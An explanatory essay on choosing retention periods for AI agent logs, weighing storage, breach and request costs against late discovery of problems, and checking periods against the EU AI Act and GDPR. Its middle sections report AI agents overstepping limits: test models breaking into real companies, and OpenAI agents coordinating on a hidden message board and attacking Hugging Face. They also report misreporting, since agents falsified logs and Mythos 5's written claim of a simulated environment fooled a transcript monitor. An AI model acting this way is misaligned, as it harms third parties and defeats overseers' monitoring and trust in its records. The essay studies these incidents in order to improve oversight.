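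The example store holds 180,000 sessions. If each session counts as one record, the yearly chance of a breach is 1%, and a breach causes a loss of $1 per session, the expected loss is $1,800 a year, or $150 a month. That is about 26 times the cost of standard object storage. The comparison also works with other breach estimates. Storing one session for a year costs about $0.0004, so at a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the expected breach loss exceeds the storage cost if exposing a session would cause more than about four cents of damage on average. That seems likely for an agent with access to a mailbox, but it may not be true for one that formats public data.

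The formula has several weaknesses, and they affect the retention period in different ways.

Any estimate of the breach probability is close to a guess. Most operators have had too few breaches to calculate a rate, and the probability depends on who can read the logs, how many copies exist and whether anyone watches for unusual downloads. It may also rise with the size of the archive, since a larger one is more attractive to steal. If so, doubling the retention period would more than double the expected loss.

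Some of the cost of a breach doesn't depend on the number of records. After any serious breach, the operator has to find out what happened, fix the weakness and often notify people. If *F* stands for these fixed costs, the estimate becomes *p × (F + N × L)*, and a shorter retention period reduces only *N × L*. An operator that calculates *L* by dividing the total cost of past breaches by the number of records will include fixed costs in *L* and overestimate what deletion saves.

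Records also differ greatly in value, and the same secret can appear in many of them. Deleting half of the *Soei* sessions might have left all five tokens in the other half and barely reduced the risk. Revoking the tokens would have made every copy useless without deleting anything. *Soei* says that the affected credentials must be replaced before anyone uses the corpus more widely. For credentials, quick replacement reduces the risk more than a short retention period does. Nobody can revoke a diagnosis, so deletion is often the only remedy for facts about people. An average loss per record also leaves out what the records reveal together.

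An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. In the example, a 1% chance of losing $180,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $1,800 a year. A large company may accept treating the two as equal, but a small one might not survive the breach. The small company can use the formula for ordinary planning and separately cap *N × L*, the loss from a breach, at the most it could afford to lose at once.

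Finally, an operator tends to count only its own losses. If Dr. Rossi's patient loses a job because a diagnosis leaked, the operator might never have to pay for that loss. A fair estimate includes that harm in *L* even though it is hard to price.

### Answering requests about old records

The GDPR gives people the right to ask what personal data an organisation holds about them and, in many cases, to have it deleted. An operator may also have to disclose logs in a lawsuit or to a regulator. Each request involves finding and reading the relevant records.

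Finding the sessions that name the requester costs little if the logs are searchable, about $1.50 to search the whole store in the example. Reading them takes longer because a log often mentions several people, and the operator mustn't give one person's data to another. If a name appears in 40 sessions and each takes ten minutes to read and redact, the request costs $400 in staff time at $60 an hour. A shorter retention period would leave fewer sessions that name the requester, though the number may not fall in proportion, because someone who dealt with the agent only last week appears only in recent logs.

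Lawsuits can involve much larger sets of records. If a dispute covered 5,000 sessions, reading them at the same speed would take more than 800 hours and cost about $50,000, or more if lawyers did the reading at a higher rate. If the operator had deleted some of the records on schedule before the dispute, there would be less to read, but it would also have lost any that could help its defence, such as one showing that a customer had approved a purchase.

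Deletion requests can be awkward because, to remove one person's data from a bundled archive file, the operator has to retrieve the file, rewrite it and delete the old version. Google Cloud charges a retrieval fee for this and, if the file is less than a year old, an early-deletion fee. It also keeps billing for *soft-deleted* files, which remain recoverable for a set time, so this charge is a useful sign that the data still exists.

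Tamper-evident logs make deletion harder. In a chained log like the *Soei* ledger, changing one event invalidates the check value of every later one, so a lawful deletion looks the same as tampering. *Soei* avoids much of this problem by keeping content out of the chain and referring to files by a coded path. An operator that chains its full logs will need a way to remove content without breaking the chain, which is much easier to design in advance than while handling the first deletion request.

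### When storage becomes the larger cost

In the worked example, standard storage costs about $6 a month, expected leak loss $150 and a single access request $400. Running more sessions won't necessarily change this order. Storage and leak loss both grow in proportion to the number of sessions held, so their ratio is the same at 1,000 sessions a day as at a million. The cost of handling requests can grow more slowly. If the operator still received only one request a month, storage would become more expensive than handling it at about 70,000 sessions a day, but more sessions usually involve more people who might make requests.

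The size of each session matters more for the comparison with leak loss. Under the same breach assumptions, standard storage costs more than leak loss once a session reaches about 45 MB. The quoting system's 56 MB rounds would exceed that size, and so would the example's own sessions if saving every model input in full made them 50 times larger, as it would in the 100-step run described earlier. The stored logs would then total about 15 TB and cost about $285 a month, and loading new logs into CloudWatch would cost more than $1,200.

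Operators in that position can save a lot without shortening the retention period for everything. They can store each message once, leave large attachments out of the log service and move older files to the archive class, where the crossing point rises to several hundred megabytes per session. These steps don't reduce the loss from a leak if the same sensitive content stays readable in the cheaper store.

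For most text logs, the price of storage is therefore a poor guide to how long to keep them. At standard rates, storing ten years of the example's logs would cost about $115 a month, but under the same assumptions the expected leak loss would be about $3,000 a month. Extending the retention period from 180 to 360 days would add about $6 in storage, $150 in expected leak loss and perhaps a few hundred dollars in request work each month. Loading and routine review would cost the same. The operator would have six more months to discover a problem while the full record of it still exists.

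## Set the retention period from how late problems are found

The value of keeping logs for those six extra months depends on how often problems are discovered that late. If an operator always learns of its agents' mistakes within a week, a five-month-old log is very unlikely to help explain one. But a 90-day schedule will delete most of the logs an operator needs if it usually learns of mistakes after four months. The operator therefore needs to estimate what share of problems it discovers within a month, within six months and so on.

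### Anthropic's search of old test runs

Anthropic made the best-documented late discovery after OpenAI disclosed its own accident, the Hugging Face attack, on 21 July 2026. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic staff began searching saved transcripts of the company's hacking tests on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into real systems.

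Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

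Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, so without the transcripts Anthropic would probably never have learned of the break-ins.

The earliest of them dated from April. Anthropic hasn't published the day, so the delay was somewhere between 85 and 114 days. On a 90-day schedule, Anthropic would have had no logs from before 24 April when it started its review. On a 30-day schedule, it would have had none from before 23 June, so its search for break-ins since April would have covered only the last month.

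The July search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs, and the break-in, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup kept it running. The model then gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

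That delay was between 182 and 242 days. The 180-day schedule from the cost example would have deleted the last of the January logs on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account of the first three incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

All of these were test runs, not customer traffic, which limits what other operators can conclude from them. Hacking tests run without the usual safeguards are more likely to go wrong than office work, and their logs are less risky to keep because the companies and secrets in them are mostly invented. Both differences favour keeping these logs longer than those of a mailbox agent. But test logs can still be harmful to keep if the test goes wrong, as it did when the Opus runs took real credentials.

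### When the clock starts and stops

Other incidents in 2026 came to light at very different speeds. The dates below come from the companies involved and from press reports.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure | Delay from act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | After 31 August | 182 to 242 days |
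| OpenAI, agents' first message-board post | 12 May | Around 26 May | 5 August | About 14 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 7 to 9 days |
| OpenAI, use of a German wiki | 2026, date unknown | Unknown | 5 September | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute, test of Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | Unknown |

Six rows are far too few to estimate a distribution, and they include only incidents that somebody found and made public. More incidents may still come to light. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that outside investigators found more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate.

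The dates also depend on which events count as the act and its discovery. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack traces the events back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote its own file to the software cache that agents later used as a message board. The first message followed on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the cache, but incident response leaders still didn't know how significant the board was. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach itself about a week after it happened.

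OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, 7 days after the intrusion ended, 69 days after the first message and 91 days after the first file. On a 90-day schedule, the log of that first file would have been due for deletion on 19 July. An investigator who wants to know how the behaviour started needs the early logs as much as those of the attack, so the operator should measure the delay from the earliest act an investigation would have to cover.

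The count should end when somebody places a hold, because scheduled deletion continues until then, even if people already know about the problem. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees had known about the agents on the German wiki for weeks before Reuters published the story. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) dates the company's public statement to Saturday 5 September.

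Disclosure has its own column because outsiders can't ask about a problem until it is disclosed. The UK institute's test is in the table only because the institute reported it, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions. An operator that expects complaints from the people its agents affect should add the time between discovery and disclosure to the delay in discovery, or place a hold on the logs until the complaints are settled.

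### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Security firms have much better statistics on people who break into computer systems. They measure *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is in a victim's systems before being detected. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, gives a median of 14 days for the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

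Some intrusions last longer than a 90-day retention period, even though the overall median is 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Intrusions that used a hidden backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Mandiant warns that victims with only 90 days of logs can't tell how such an intruder got in, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises keeping logs for well over 90 days.

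Agents differ from human intruders in one way that could lengthen the delay before discovery and another that could shorten it. A person who stays in a network for months keeps giving the defenders new chances to notice. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved only about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nothing happened afterward that might have drawn attention. This suggests that a problem missed in the first few days could stay hidden for a long time. But an agent's operator has a record of nearly everything it did, which the victim of an intruder never has. Anthropic found three old break-ins within a day of starting to look. The delay therefore depends heavily on when someone decides to search, and Anthropic searched when it did because of a competitor's accident.

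Organizations will always learn of some problems from outsiders. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone else, including 14% in which the attackers told the victim themselves.

### A rule for choosing the period

Delays and costs can be combined into a rule. Take one month's batch of full logs and define four quantities:

- *r* is the number of problems in the batch that someone can be expected to discover eventually and want to investigate.
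- *V* is the value, in dollars, of still having the full log when that happens.
- *c* is the carrying cost of the batch per month.
- *f(t)* is the density of the discovery delay, so that a share *f(t) × dt* of the problems comes to light in the short interval *dt* after *t* months.

Suppose the batch is *T* months old and the operator considers keeping it for another short interval *dt*. The expected benefit is *r × V × f(T) × dt* and the cost is *c × dt*. Keeping the batch is worthwhile while the benefit is larger, so the operator should delete it when

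*r × V × f(T) = c*

This assumes that discoveries become rarer as the logs age. If discoveries peak late, perhaps because of an annual audit, the two sides can be equal at two different ages. The later age is then the candidate retention period, but the operator also has to check that the total benefit up to that age exceeds the total cost.

The simplest density that falls with age is the exponential, under which a problem that is still hidden has the same chance of coming to light in any month, however old it is. If the mean delay is *m* months, then *f(T) = (1/m) × e^(−T/m)*, and solving for *T* gives

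*T = m × ln(rV / (mc))*

If *rV* is smaller than *mc*, the logs aren't worth keeping for this purpose at all.

Suppose the mean delay is 3 months, *r* is 0.02 (one problem in about four years of logs), *V* is $500,000 and *c* is $300. Then *rV* is $10,000 and *mc* is $900. The logarithm of their ratio is about 2.41, which gives a retention period of 7.2 months. If the carrying cost is $1,000, the period falls to 3.6 months. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions a day, storage, expected leak loss and one access request a month came to roughly $90 per monthly batch. At that cost, the period would be nearly 11 months.

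The next table compares several periods for a carrying cost of $300 a month. All sums are for one monthly batch.

| Retention period | Problems discovered in time | Expected benefit | Total carrying cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | $2,800 | $300 | $2,500 |
| 3 months | 63% | $6,300 | $900 | $5,400 |
| 6 months | 86% | $8,600 | $1,800 | $6,800 |
| 7.2 months | 91% | $9,100 | $2,200 | $6,900 |
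| 12 months | 98% | $9,800 | $3,600 | $6,200 |
| 24 months | Over 99% | $10,000 | $7,200 | $2,800 |

Even at the best period, 9% of the problems are found after the logs have been deleted. On these assumptions, keeping the logs long enough to cover them would cost more than it would save. The exact period doesn't seem to matter much, since six months is almost as good as 7.2 in the table. Deleting the logs 4.8 months too early costs about $2,100 per batch, compared with about $700 for keeping them 4.8 months too long. That favours erring on the long side, provided the operator hasn't underestimated *c* by leaving out the harm that a leak would do to other people.

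Because of the logarithm, large changes in *V* make moderate changes in the period. Doubling *V* to $1 million adds *m × ln 2*, or about 2.1 months. Doubling *r* adds the same amount, and doubling *c* subtracts it. These changes are proportionally larger when the logs are barely worth keeping, because the period is short. If *V* were $50,000, the period would be about ten days.

The rate of problems varies widely between agents. Anthropic's hacking tests produced four known incidents between January and July, or roughly one every two months. If *r* were 0.5 and the other inputs stayed the same, the retention period would be about 17 months.

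As the mean delay grows, the retention period first lengthens and then shortens. It rises from 7.2 months at a mean delay of 3 months to 10.3 at 6 months. At a mean delay of 24 months it falls back to 7.9, because so few problems come to light in any one month that keeping the logs longer isn't worthwhile.

### Deleted logs make delays look shorter

An operator would normally estimate *m* from its own incidents, but if it has been deleting logs, that estimate will be too low. Suppose the true mean delay is 3 months and the operator has always deleted logs after 3 months. If it can confirm and date a problem only while the log still exists, it will count only the 63% of problems found within 3 months, and their mean delay is 1.25 months. It will also underestimate *r*, at about 0.013. With these estimates the formula gives 3.5 months, which is half the correct period but close enough to the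 current schedule that the operator will wrongly conclude the schedule was about right.

If the operator adopts the new period, collects more incidents and keeps repeating the estimate, the result rises only slightly and levels off at about 4.9 months. It never reaches 7.2 months because, under each period, the operator misses the discoveries that would justify a longer one.

Anthropic's break-ins are an extreme case because deleting the transcripts would have hidden the incidents themselves as well as their causes. An operator that had deleted those transcripts would have recorded no late discoveries, and might have concluded that 90 days was long enough.

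The effect is the same when the software never made the records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the safety filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms and the logging of flagged traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone looking for that traffic later had to search the raw transcripts. An operator that relies on short alerts and deletes the full text early would have no transcripts to search.

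The most practical correction is for the operator to list every problem, including those whose logs are gone, with the dates of the act, the discovery and any hold. A complaint, bank statement or event record can often date the act well enough. Any average delay from before the operator kept such a list is best treated as a minimum.

Most operators would learn nothing from keeping a random sample of full logs for longer. With *r* at 0.02, a 5% sample would contain about one problem every 83 years. It makes more sense to keep every log from a group of agents whose records contain little personal data, which is usually true of test runs, although the delays in finding their problems may differ from those for other agents.

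### What a log is worth when somebody needs it

*V* is the least certain input. One way to estimate it is to consider what the operator would have to do without the log. Mandiant points out that organisations with no proof of what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose that. Suppose an agent had access to 60,000 customer records and notifying each customer costs $10. A log proving that the agent opened only ten records would save nearly $600,000 in notices alone. If the agent could reach only its own user's calendar, the log would save very little on notices, and *V* would have to come from another use of the log, such as finding a fault that affects every user.

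An operator can also use a log to correct its own first explanation. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It later re-ran the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts, changing the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently. An event record alone would not have been enough for this experiment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the July account had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

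Logs may also be worth less if the agents could have altered them, so an operator should lower *V* somewhat in that case. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

### When a few problems surface very late

The exponential density probably underestimates how often very long delays occur. If human dwell times followed it with a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 400 would last longer than 122 days, but half of Mandiant's espionage cases lasted longer than that. If an operator fitted the exponential to the 14-day median and kept the other inputs from the main example, it would get a retention period of 79 days. This is close to the 90 days that Mandiant calls standard and considers too short for the slowest intrusions.

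A distribution in which very long delays are more common has a *heavier tail*. One example with the same mean of 3 months is *f(T) = (2/3) / (1 + T/3)³*. Keeping *rV* at $10,000, the two densities give these periods:

| Carrying cost per month | Exponential delays | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.6 months | 2.6 months |
| $300 | 7.2 months | 5.4 months |
| $30 | 14.1 months | 15.2 months |
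| $10 | 17.4 months | 23.2 months |

When logs are expensive to hold, a heavier tail shortens the retention period. The two distributions have the same mean, so the one with more very late discoveries must also have more early ones and fewer in between. The operator therefore keeps the logs long enough for most of the early discoveries to be made, then deletes them. If holding the logs costs less than about $44 a month in this example, keeping them for the late discoveries is worth the cost.

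This assumes that a log is worth the same no matter when the problem is found, and that assumption may matter more than the shape of the tail. Suppose automatic monitoring catches 80% of problems after an average of about three weeks (0.75 months), while the other 20% take an average of 12 months. The overall mean is still 3 months. At a carrying cost of $300, the rule gives a period of 3.1 months if every log is worth $500,000, but 12.3 months if logs of the slower 20% are worth $2.5 million each.

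It is unclear whether agent problems found late are more serious. Among human intruders, spies are both patient and harmful. But in the one case available for agents, the January break-in, Anthropic is less worried about the incident that took longest to find than about the other three, largely because the model there repeatedly tried to abandon the task. An operator could reasonably calculate the period both ways and, if the answers are as far apart as 3 and 12 months, use the longer one for agents with access to money or other people's systems.

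There is better evidence that monitoring still leaves some problems to be found late. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. A monitor like this would catch many problems sooner, but those with the most persuasive written reasoning would be found months later, if at all.

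### Searching the logs before deleting them

Finding problems sooner is often cheaper than keeping logs for longer. In the main example, cutting the mean delay from 3 months to 1 shortens the best retention period from 7.2 months to 3.5, and a larger share of problems is found in time. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen praised the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested that claim.

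An operator that can't monitor every run as it happens could at least search each batch of logs shortly before deleting it. Anthropic's wider search is a useful model because it ran in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. At the earlier cost example's rate of about 43 cents per session, having a language model read 2% of a month's 30,000 sessions would cost around $250, less than the $300 for holding the batch one more month.

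The saving depends on a filter that suits the agent. Almost every session of an agent whose main job is browsing the web would contain a web address, so its operator would need a narrower filter, such as one for logins to accounts outside an approved list. A search also finds only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to look for. It has to include every log due for deletion, because the January break-in was in transcripts that Anthropic's first search had left out.

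## Fit the period to legal minimums and limits

A retention period that balances the burden of keeping logs against the risk of discovering problems late is only a proposal until the operator checks it against the law. The law may require keeping some records longer and allow keeping others for less time. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the main minimum and the GDPR sets the main limit. Neither has special rules for agents. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, adds that the GDPR was written when people mostly decided in advance how a system would use personal data. An agent may start some of that processing itself.

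### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. They place duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it professionally, though one company can be both.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates when a deployer uses it. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

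Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long to keep the resulting logs. Providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, according to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. Article 26(6), as reproduced on the unofficial site Springlex, applies this minimum "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law", in particular data protection law.

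Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the 180-day schedule in the earlier cost example would be slightly too short for a high-risk system. A 190-day schedule would fix this at almost no cost.

Providers must also tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must give authorities access to the logs on request. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that EU financial law requires them to keep.

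None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, says that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

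### Which agents count as high-risk

Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration. Datenschutz-notizen gives as examples systems that filter job applications, prioritise emergency patients or score borrowers. An agent that does any of these jobs would normally be high-risk, even if people supervise it closely. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

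The agent that schedules a visit to Dr. Rossi would probably fall outside the list of high-risk uses, even though it handles health data. The list would cover the same agent if a hospital used it to rank emergency patients by urgency. A company that gives a general office agent a high-risk job should also check Article 25, because changing a system's intended purpose can make the company its provider.

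An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The 2026 amendment narrows "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or automation. An agent that books maintenance visits for a lift wouldn't count, but one that decides when to stop the lift for safety reasons might.

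The AI Act therefore sets no minimum retention period for the logs of most mailbox and coding agents, and their operators have to justify the whole period under the GDPR.

### Whether the minimum covers full content

Article 12 uses "logs" to mean automatically recorded events. It doesn't mention reasoning traces, prompts or complete outputs, so it can be read in several ways.

On a narrow reading, event records are enough. The best support is Article 12's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If every high-risk log had to contain input data, there would be little reason to list it for this one use, and only for matches.

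Bare event records may not serve the article's purposes. In one of datenschutz-notizen's examples, the logs reveal that a hiring system has begun to reject candidates from a particular area. A record containing only "application screened, success" could not reveal this. Datenschutz-notizen describes logs as records of events, actions and relevant data inputs. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends an inference log, which records each use of the model with metadata, partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Both suggest a middle reading, under which the log needs some content but only what serves one of the three purposes. For the hiring system, the applicant's region and the outcome would be enough to reveal the pattern, so the full CV could stay out of the log.

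*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad handoffs or lapses in human oversight. Logs would then also need to show who delegated, checked and corrected what. This is a good argument for richer event records but a weaker one for reasoning traces, since a model's reasoning wouldn't show whether a human reviewer had read the result.

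The middle reading fits the text best. A regulator might still decide that when an agent chooses its own steps, its actions can't be traced without a record of its reasoning. No court could have ruled on this yet, because the duties haven't taken effect.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs "automatically generated" by the system for six months. Most agent software generates full logs automatically, so a literal reading would cover everything in them, including content that Article 12 never required. It seems more natural to give "logs" the same meaning in both articles. A deployer can reduce the uncertainty by deciding before a run what the software will write. For example, if the software never copies a CV into the log, the deployer doesn't have to work out when to delete it.

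### The GDPR's limit has no number

Under the GDPR, the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For an agent at work, this is usually the principal. The *data minimisation* rule limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so it affects which fields a log should contain. The *storage limitation* rule limits how long those fields can identify anyone. Neither rule sets a number of days, but the controller must be able to show that it complies with both.

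Data used solely for public-interest archiving, research or statistics can be kept longer, with safeguards. A company that also uses its logs for debugging or complaints couldn't rely on this exception to keep all of them longer.

The GDPR also requires a legal basis for keeping a log, and two of its six are the most useful here. The first is a *legal obligation* on the controller to keep the record. The second is *legitimate interests*, such as investigating an agent's mistakes. This basis applies only if the log is necessary for that interest and the interests or rights of the people in the log don't outweigh it. The attendees of the union meeting never chose to deal with the scheduling agent, and their interests count as much as the user's.

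The scheduling agent's log contains two of Article 9's special categories of data, health data and trade union membership. Legitimate interests alone can't justify keeping such data. The controller also needs one of Article 9's exceptions, such as explicit consent or the defence of a legal claim.

Article 17(3) lets the controller refuse a request for erasure where it needs the data for one of these reasons:

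- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

For agent logs, legal obligations and legal claims matter most, and each covers only the data necessary for it. A dispute over one purchase may justify keeping that run's log, but not refusing to erase the logs of that customer's other 300 runs.

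### How a test database became unlawful

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the EU Court of Justice applied storage limitation to data that a company had forgotten. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. The database was still there in September 2019, when an ethical hacker told Digi he had accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent one line of the test database as proof.

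Digi fixed the flaw, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints, around €248,000. Digi appealed, and the Hungarian court asked the EU Court whether making the copy and keeping it were compatible with the GDPR.

The Court answered that making the copy could be lawful. Correcting errors in a customer database is closely linked to serving those customers, so the new purpose could be compatible with the original one. But keeping the copy after the tests and corrections was unlawful, because processing that starts out lawful can become unlawful once the data has served its purpose. Digi argued that it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, and the Court held that this made no difference.

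Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Hungarian court upheld the finding on storage and annulled the one on purpose. The regulator then set a new fine of 80 million forints, about €208,000. That is roughly 65 cents for each person whose data the hacker could reach, excluding legal and repair costs. Besides late deletion, the fine reflected poor security, including weak encryption and a vulnerability that had been publicly known for nine years.

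Agent operators often make similar copies. An engineer might export a week of full logs to find out why an agent keeps calling the wrong tool, fix the fault and leave the export in a shared folder. The export can then stay there for years, even if the main store deletes its logs on schedule. It needs its own deletion date because its purpose ends once the engineer has confirmed the fix.

### What regulators recommend

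The CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a recommendation from the French data protection regulator, suggests a retention period of six months to one year for logs of what authorised users do in systems that hold personal data. The CNIL considers this long enough to identify most breaches without building up a store that invites attacks or misuse.

A controller can keep logs for more than a year if it uses them for internal checks on misuse. It should show that misuse would seriously endanger the people concerned, for example because the system handles sensitive data on a large scale. It should also have documented procedures for regular checks and for investigating reports. The usual maximum is then three years. Longer periods are possible where a law requires them, where the logs have a specific use such as proving access to court documents, or where investigators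 need old logs to recognise an attack they have only recently learned about. The controller should give precise written reasons.

The CNIL also says a controller can't justify its retention period merely by citing the limitation period for criminal offences that misuse of the data might involve.

The recommendation isn't binding and predates today's agents, but the CNIL still uses the range. According to an article on Mondaq, the CNIL repeated the figures in a 2026 recommendation on web-filtering servers and asked for specific reasons for anything longer. The 7.2-month period in the previous section's main example is within the range. A hacking-test schedule of 17 months would need additional reasons, though test logs that contain no personal data fall outside the GDPR.

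The range fits event records much better than full logs. The CNIL describes a log that records who did what, when, and to which data, and that refers to the data without copying it. A full log of the scheduling agent contains the discharge note itself. An operator that cites the CNIL to justify keeping full logs for a year would be relying on advice about a different kind of record.

*How long can we keep logs for?*, which the UK's ICO updated in November 2025, tells organisations to base the retention period on their business need, without suggesting a range of periods. They should allow for internal investigations or criminal proceedings that may take longer, and check whether another law sets a period. They should then consider the volume of logs, the space to store them safely, and whether staff can review and retrieve them efficiently. The ICO wrote this page for law enforcement processing,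 so a company can consider the same factors but can't treat the page as a rule for office agents.

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents, following a shorter analysis by the ICO (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*). The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats logs as one form of an agent's memory. Logs can protect people by making the agent's actions traceable, but they can also be used to watch the agent's users too closely. The AEPD includes excessive retention among the threats, and strict retention periods and selective no-log policies among the countermeasures. People's rights to access, correct and erase their data extend to the logs, and the AEPD wants controllers to build in ways to honour those rights from the start.

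The AEPD observes that when a company uses the same agent for several purposes, a shared component such as the language model may log the prompts from all of them together. If one file contains hiring decisions, calendar requests and expense claims, a single retention period will be too long for some of them or too short for others. The runtime should therefore label every entry with its purpose, or write each purpose to a separate log.

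The schedule also has to cover the copies that agents keep outside the log. CIANum points out that each agent in a system may have its own memory, some of it shared, so an agent may keep using the contents of a sensitive file after its user has deleted the file.

### Where the two laws conflict

For most records, a single retention period can satisfy both a minimum in one law and a limit in another.

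In 2028, the deployer of a high-risk hiring agent will have a legal obligation to keep the agent's event records for the first six months. That obligation gives the deployer a legal basis for keeping them, and Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets it refuse to erase whatever the obligation covers. The rest of the GDPR still applies under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the deployer must also keep unnecessary data out of the records, protect them and answer access requests.

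The exception for data protection law probably matters only where a rule other than the GDPR sets a definite shorter limit for particular data. The GDPR allows storage for as long as it is necessary, and the AI Act's duty makes it necessary for the six months. Datenschutz-notizen similarly treats the six months as support for a retention schedule, but warns that a controller still has to consider the specific data.

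After six months, the AI Act requires only a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the controller must justify how much longer it keeps the logs. An operator whose agent isn't high-risk must justify its retention period from the first day. Every deployer must do the same until the Act's duties start, because it can't rely on a legal obligation that doesn't yet apply.

The harder conflict is over full content. Deleting reasoning traces after four months violates the AI Act if the literal reading of Article 26(6) is right, but keeping them for two more months without a purpose violates the GDPR if the narrower reading is right. The deployer can either show that its own investigations need the traces for six months, which makes the period lawful on both readings, or configure the software not to write them.

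Biometric identification is also difficult because the deployer can't remove the sensitive part from the record, since the system must be able to log the input data behind a match. A legal obligation can justify keeping that data, but the risk to the person remains, so there is little excuse for keeping it longer than required.

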